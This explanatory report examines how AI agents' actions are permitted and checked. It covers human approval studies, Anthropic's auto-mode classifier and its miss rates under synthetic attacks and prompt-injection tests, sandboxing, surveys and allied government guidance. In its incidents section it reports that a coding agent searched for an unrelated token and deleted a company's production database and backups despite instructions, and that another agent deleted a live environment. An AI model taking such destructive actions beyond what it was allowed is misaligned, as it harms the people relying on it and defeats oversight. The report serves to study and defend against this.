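A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests the user refuses, and f the share of legitimate requests the user refuses:

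approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

An approval rate is almost useless for judging how well people review requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, users who refuse 3% of legitimate requests will approve 96.9% of all requests if they catch every harmful one and 97.0% if they catch none.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users are willing to refuse, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because of safety concerns.

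A direct test has to include requests known to be harmful. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). This is below the catch rate of about 20% needed to make review worthwhile in the earlier threshold example. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

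The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If they had reviewed everything it allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

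The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. Still, developers would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match auto mode. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product. The study doesn't compare how often people and auto mode refused harmless commands.

### How approval habits change

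Experienced users of an agent rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic studied everyone who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 and used it interactively, according to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

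Experienced users therefore seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This works only for mistakes they can see and undo. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences. The most experienced users are also a self-selected group, since people who disliked the product would have stopped using it.

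Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several agents, including GitHub Copilot and Codex. They asked about seven types of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking the code can't replace checking the actions, because an agent can read a password or delete a database without leaving a trace in the code.

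Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many requests they approved. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers online, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

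*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. A system that turns repeated approvals into standing permissions could therefore grant access based on approvals people gave because they were tired. The practitioners also cared whether an action matched what they had asked for and whether they could undo it.

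### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions a user has to make by letting an agent work freely inside fixed boundaries. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which the operating system lets the agent change files only in the current working folder, and a proxy outside the sandbox limits which servers it can contact. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts. If the agent needs to cross a boundary, the user decides whether to allow it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

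A sandbox needs to restrict both the agent's network access and which files it can change. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox and then gain network access. With both restrictions in place, the agent can still delete the wrong files in the working folder.

An 84% reduction leaves 16 of every 100 permission prompts. If those 16 include all the harmful requests, harmful requests make up about six times as large a share of the prompts as before, and each prompt deserves more attention. Anthropic gives no figures on whether users reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully or whether the agent did less harm.

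The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers also keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The agent holds a restricted credential, and a proxy checks each request, including which branch it would change, before attaching the user's real credential. A similar proxy could limit the damage from the broad token in the GitHub assistant example.

Anthropic now puts more engineering effort into containment than into supervision, because any probabilistic approver will sometimes miss a dangerous action. It acknowledges that many of its most surprising security failures have involved containment.

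### A model in place of the user

Auto mode gives most of the remaining decisions to a language model. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
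3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

Auto mode's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. A fast first stage decides whether to allow the action and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

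Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

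The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The measured miss rate was 17%, but the test had only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the branch's history.

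Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about a third of tasks with 100 harmless calls would have at least one call wrongly blocked, if the errors are independent. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore lets the agent continue, giving it the reason and telling it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

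In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on four of its plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan. A project's own settings file can't switch auto mode on, which is sensible because a stranger may have written that file.

### Outside tests of automatic approval

The miss rate depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 prompts written so that the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not, such as a request to clean up branches or cancel a job. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. Of these, 51 never reached the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't have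 stopped them. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it judged and blocked 22 of 69 acceptable ones.

The prompts were ambiguous by design, so the 81% miss rate isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. But asking the user would help most with ambiguous requests, since only the user knows what they meant.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later helped Anthropic strengthen the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

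Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the sessions and found such harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentage for auto mode would also be lower, without any gain in safety, if the system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

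Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the one comparison between auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent, a Codex mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% when Codex had full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

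The Codex figures are more informative about automatic approval than the Claude figures, because Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had very few successful attacks left to prevent.

### Letting users write the rules

Users could also make permission decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 necessary actions and 7 that went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

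One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model had already allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
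|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were later asked about. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without affecting the task, but only ten of the 35 people chose it.

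The results also cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts lead to better review. With model review, seven of every ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 when users had to approve every action, but people with model review still allowed 46% of the overreaching actions. However, the study took about 11 minutes, too short to show whether fewer prompts would prevent fatigue over months of work.

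Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might welcome. Excluding those calls, the approval rates were 32%, 40% and 61%. Participants may also have been more permissive because they had no real money or data at stake. They felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the difference in protection.

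A more informative prompt might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that shows what the next action would accomplish together with earlier ones. Participants decided faster and understood more with this screen than with a log containing the same evidence. They also gave fewer unsafe approvals, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

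### Predicting what users would choose

If people dislike both prompts and firm rules, software could try to predict their answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a study that asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share in areas such as health, travel and finance. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and those of similar people.

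The model correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused, or about 350 out of 2,319. Its high-confidence predictions were more accurate, but they left 74.1% of decisions to the user. The test counted only "always share" and "never share" answers. It left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are probably harder to predict.

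The study also measured participants' over-sharing, which such a model would copy. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants shared this data 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't. To avoid copying this over-sharing, the assistant would need its own check on what the task requires.

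### Risk signals for agents in Microsoft Entra

Companies can also control agents through the identity system that issues their credentials. In Microsoft Entra, an agent needs an access token to reach email, files or another agent, and Conditional Access policies determine whether it gets one. Unusual behaviour raises an agent's risk level, and a policy can refuse tokens to high-risk agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the level also rises when the agent acts for a user whose account looks compromised, or when an administrator confirms that the agent has been taken over.

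This protection depends on how the administrator sets it up. Entra allows every token request from an agent unless a policy blocks it. An agent can have both its own identity and a separate user account for systems that accept only users, and a policy for one doesn't cover the other. If people can reach an agent without signing in through Entra, Conditional Access can't check those requests.

Administrators can label each agent with its department or approval status and write policies for each label. Without labels, a new agent faces the same controls as one that the company has vetted. Entra can also grant permissions through packages that require approval and expire, whereas permissions that an administrator grants directly have no built-in expiry date.

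Conditional Access runs its checks when an agent requests a token, so it can cut off an agent that is behaving strangely but can't evaluate each email the agent sends with a valid token. It therefore complements checks on individual tool calls rather than replacing them.

Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rates or other outcome data, such as how many flagged agents were really compromised or how much legitimate work the policies have blocked. A company could estimate some of this by replaying its own sign-in logs, as researchers did for website log-ins, and counting the agents that each risk level would have stopped. It would also have to investigate a sample of the agents that the system rated low risk, because a count of alarms doesn't include the attacks that the system missed.

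## Incidents, surveys and official guidance

Some attacks and mistakes that monitoring misses become public later. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct. In two, attackers used stolen access tokens that people had granted to AI products. In the other two, a coding agent reportedly deleted a working system.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft and Vercel

Drift is an AI sales chat agent made by the software company Salesloft. It uses OAuth tokens to connect to a business's Salesforce account, which stores customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 to 18 August 2025. The attacker counted the records of each type, then ran queries, including one for up to 10,000 support cases. The attacker was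 probably looking for passwords and access keys in the exported data. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, later made the stronger claim that the attackers had taken data from more than 700.

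The stolen tokens let the attacker read accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in bulk. A sales chat agent plausibly needs only to look up one customer at a time and record new enquiries. Larsen and colleagues don't list the permissions each customer had granted, so the extent of the unneeded access is inferred from the attacker's queries.

The web hosting company Vercel had a similar breach, which became public in April 2026. An employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office product from Context.ai and granted it "Allow All" permissions, almost certainly more than it needed. According to Field Effect, Context.ai concluded that an intruder in its systems had probably stolen some users' tokens and used one to enter the employee's Google Workspace account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that somebody then offered the stolen data for $2 million.

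### Deleted systems at PocketOS and Amazon

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, the company's test environment, when it found that a credential didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file.

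Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. One request deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The staging task could have been done without permission to delete anything in production.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that both companies say the data has since been restored.

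Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token can do everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab responds for Railway that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the set-up process didn't make this choice obvious. These limits restrict which systems a token can reach. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But a token for managing production domains needs access to production, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that Railway could have issued one without the power to delete.

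The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, since the model composed it afterwards.

The fourth case is a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild an environment, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as its operator. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case.

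Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts describe excess permission. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The permissions would have allowed this, but it is unclear whether an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete the environment.

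### Which controls might have worked

The table gives a judgement on each control, assuming that everything else had happened in the same way.

| Incident | Fixed limit | Lease | Risk score | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Likely, with a ban on bulk exports | Unlikely if the token renews itself | Plausible, from unfamiliar networks and large queries | Plausible, if Salesforce had asked the customer before an export |
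| Vercel | Likely, with a ban on unapproved apps | Plausible, if access had ended before the theft | Plausible, from an unfamiliar network | Failed with the employee; an administrator might have refused |
| PocketOS | Likely, with a token for domains only | Likely, if the token had expired after the domain work | Uncertain | Plausible, if the prompt had named the production database |
| AWS | Likely, with the intended role | Unlikely, since the work was under way | Uncertain | Plausible, with a second engineer |

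A lease would have done little to protect Drift's customers because the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Stopping the theft would have required tying each renewal to a task or a new check.

The Drift attack is the strongest argument for using a risk score. Some of the attacker's requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and some came from software that called itself "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Both could have raised a risk score like the ones websites use for log-ins. But other requests came from ordinary cloud servers, which made them harder to distinguish from a legitimate service's requests.

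The deletion request at PocketOS carried a valid token, and Railway's interface handled it like a request from any automated deployment script. A risk score based on identity would have been low. A score that counted irreversible damage would have flagged the request, but a simple rule to ask before deleting any production volume would have caught it too. The user's approval would then have depended on how the approval prompt was worded. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a user who saw the raw command might not have realised that it meant the production database.

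Railway instead now delays deletions requested through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those requested on its website, and users can undo them in the meantime. This reduces the loss from a bad request without anyone having to estimate how likely a request is to be bad. A delay can't recover leaked data, so it wouldn't have helped Drift's customers.

### Why hindsight is weak evidence

Fixed limits do best in the table partly because of hindsight, since anyone who knows which action caused the harm can write a rule that blocks it. A ban on bulk exports would have hindered the Drift thief, but it would also stop a customer's legitimate nightly backup. Incident reports can suggest which harms a control would catch, but they contain no information about the legitimate work it would block.

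They can't show how often such harm occurs either. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, whereas nobody hears about a token that expired before a thief could use it. We also don't know how many agents hold equally broad tokens without trouble.

The reasoning also assumes that the agent or attacker would have stopped at the first obstacle. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by looking for another credential, and it might have kept searching if the domain token had had narrower permissions. The Drift attacker could have split a large export into smaller queries to stay below a threshold.

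The main accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed both vendors, while Railway and Amazon were defending their products. Context.ai said that Vercel's own settings appeared to have allowed the broad grant. The public GitHub injection demonstration avoids such disputes because the researchers built the test themselves, but that also means it isn't evidence of an attack in ordinary use.

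### What organisations report

Surveys could supply the missing frequencies, but companies that sell agent security pay for many of them. The most quoted figure, that 9% of organisations can stop a harmful agent action before it completes, comes from Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026). The report uses a Netskope-supported survey of 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals from early 2026. Respondents said whether their organisation could prevent a risky AI-driven action, such as an agent deleting a code repository, before it happened.

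| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, with prevention built into the path of the request | 9% |
| Partially: some actions but not all | 24% |
| No, we would see it only in the logs afterwards | 35% |
| No, we have no visibility into agent actions | 32% |

A third of respondents could therefore block at least some actions, yet the report's summary says that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after the event. The summary also applies the 9% to organisations that run agents, although that percentage covers everyone surveyed, including the 34% that used agents only in experiments and the 10% that had banned them. A company that has banned agents has less reason to buy a system for intercepting their actions.

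The stated margin of error, 2.77 percentage points, covers only chance differences between samples, not errors by respondents who misjudge their own systems. Nobody tested whether the 9% could stop an agent. Netskope sells the kind of control the question is about.

In the same survey, 53% of respondents said AI tools or agents could write to their collaboration software, 40% to email, 25% to code repositories and 8% to the identity systems that control who has access, while 29% gave them read-only access. Although 62% applied Zero Trust to AI security at least in part, 65% said their Zero Trust controls couldn't secure non-human identities, the accounts that software and agents use.

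Netskope also sponsored a May 2026 survey of 275 IT and security leaders in US civilian and defence agencies. Kovalsky reports that 78% wanted agencies to manage AI agents within Zero Trust, but only 11% had fully integrated AI into it. Only 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI activity through APIs. Kovalsky does not give the survey questions.

Vendors can influence surveys published by non-profits. The security company Token Security commissioned a report on agent governance from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. According to The Paypers, the survey had 418 respondents in January 2026, and nearly two thirds reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The agent security company Zenity paid for another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, and helped write its questionnaire, which drew 445 responses in late 2025.

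The surveys disagree on how much visibility organizations have into their agents. Most respondents to the Token Security survey reported strong visibility, while a third of Cybersecurity Insiders' respondents had none. The surveys also measured incidents differently. Nearly two thirds of Token Security's respondents reported an incident, and 43% of those, or about 28% of all respondents, had suffered operational disruption. Cybersecurity Insiders asked about operational problems caused by an AI tool, and 37% of respondents reported one, with 29% describing a minor nuisance and 8% a significant disruption.

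The Token Security survey also found that organisations base decisions about agents more on the risk of the action and human authorisation than on static permissions. This suggests that risk-based policies appeal to security staff. But "action risk" could mean anything from a calculated score to a manager's opinion, and an organisation can report such a policy without enforcing it.

In a broader survey of agent deployments by the analyst firm EMA, 19% of respondents said most of their unsuccessful pilots had been paused indefinitely, TechInformed reports. EMA also asked about harmful effects, but its category for measurable impact combined data exposure with financial, operational and reputational damage, and the report gives no breakdown by severity. Academic surveys have fewer commercial ties, but the survey of 203 developers discussed earlier covered individuals' approval habits, not what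 their employers' systems could block.

### The allied guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The document makes recommendations and describes its content as general, although Kovalsky calls knowing an agent's reach "a named federal security requirement".

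Its advice on permissions is close to the elastic schemes described earlier. An agent should have only the resources, operations and time that its task requires. Developers should adjust privileges for each sub-task and revoke elevated privileges as soon as it ends. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and high-impact actions should require credentials issued at the time of the action. A central policy decision point should check every request, because a decision made once at start-up may no longer be valid when an attacker exploits it.

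The guidance recommends monitoring an agent's internal processes, tool calls and privilege changes as well as its final output. Unusual behaviour should trigger alerts or pauses, and unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce the agent's permissions. Agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs. The agencies acknowledge that logs of long agent sessions are large and repetitive, which makes the important events hard to find.

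Under the guidance, a person should approve high-impact actions, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, before they happen. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests approval by several agents. That may add less protection than it seems to, because agents often fail together, as they did in the test runs Mohammadi analysed.

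The agencies partly endorse scoring in their guidance. They recommend "agent reputation and trust scoring mechanisms", with lower trust after anomalous behaviour, and ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Organisations could combine these into a risk score, but the agencies give no formula, scale or threshold, and don't say that a number should decide access. They also present no measurements of how well the recommended controls work.

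The advice to keep to low-risk tasks is harder to apply than it sounds. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. Booking a gym class seems low-risk, and the PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a test environment, but in both cases the agent's access created the danger. Classifying individual actions, as the guidance also recommends, addresses this risk better than classifying tasks.

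Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the same month, focuses on responsibility. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it tells organisations to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access, who monitors it and who can stop it. It also says an agent isn't ready to use if they can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

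### NIST's unfinished project

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 consists mainly of questions. NIST asks how to establish least privilege and whether policies can change with an agent's context. In its example, an agent gains new tools and combines data from several sources. Somebody must then decide how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user may see it.

The paper proposes building on existing standards. OAuth would be used to grant access, and SPIFFE, a system for giving software a cryptographic identity, could establish which agent is requesting it. Another candidate, Next Generation Access Control, can update a policy in response to events. For example, an organisation could use it to withdraw an agent's access to private files after the agent reads a stranger's message. NIST also wants to track where prompts and data come from, to support "risk determinations", but it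 doesn't propose a numerical score. A score calculated with a fixed formula would fit its October principle that access decisions should be deterministic, but scores from a language model would not, because those scores vary.

Two questions in the paper are how to keep records that nobody can alter and how to link an agent's identity to the person who authorises its actions. The paper limits the first project to agents inside organisations, where administrators can see and control more, and leaves out agents from untrusted sources.

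Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises them and invites further comments on a rolling basis. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with an example built from commercial products. In November 2026, it was still planning the demonstration, so organisations had no tested NIST design to copy.

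### Must a person always be involved?

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about whether a human always has to be in the loop. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said one does. He also stressed keeping personal and law enforcement information inside agency networks. A later review cannot undo a leak of such information, which is a good reason to involve a person beforehand.

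Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited contract support. Rojas would let agents do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring. Agents should get minimal privileges of their own, Rojas said, and shouldn't inherit those of the employees who use them, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon.

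Arithmetic supports Rojas on routine steps. If an agency's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one, review takes about 42 hours, a full day's work for more than five people. Those reviewers might also catch few dangerous commands, judging by how few Anthropic's paid testers refused.

But Rojas's approach depends on the restrictions being right, because reports made afterwards cannot prevent damage that takes nine seconds. With monitoring alone, PocketOS would have learned only that its database was gone. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, who spoke at the same event, wanted every agent to have a kill switch, which also helps only if somebody has time to use it.

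The allied guidance falls between the two officials' positions. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions and automatic checks on everything else. If 2% of the 10,000 calls qualified, review at the same speed would take 50 minutes a day, and reviewers would have time to spend much longer on each call. Someone still has to identify that 2% correctly. The PocketOS agent deleted the database through a general-purpose command line, so checking calls against a list of dangerous tools would not have caught the deletion. Railway was better placed to ask for approval because it received the request to delete a volume.
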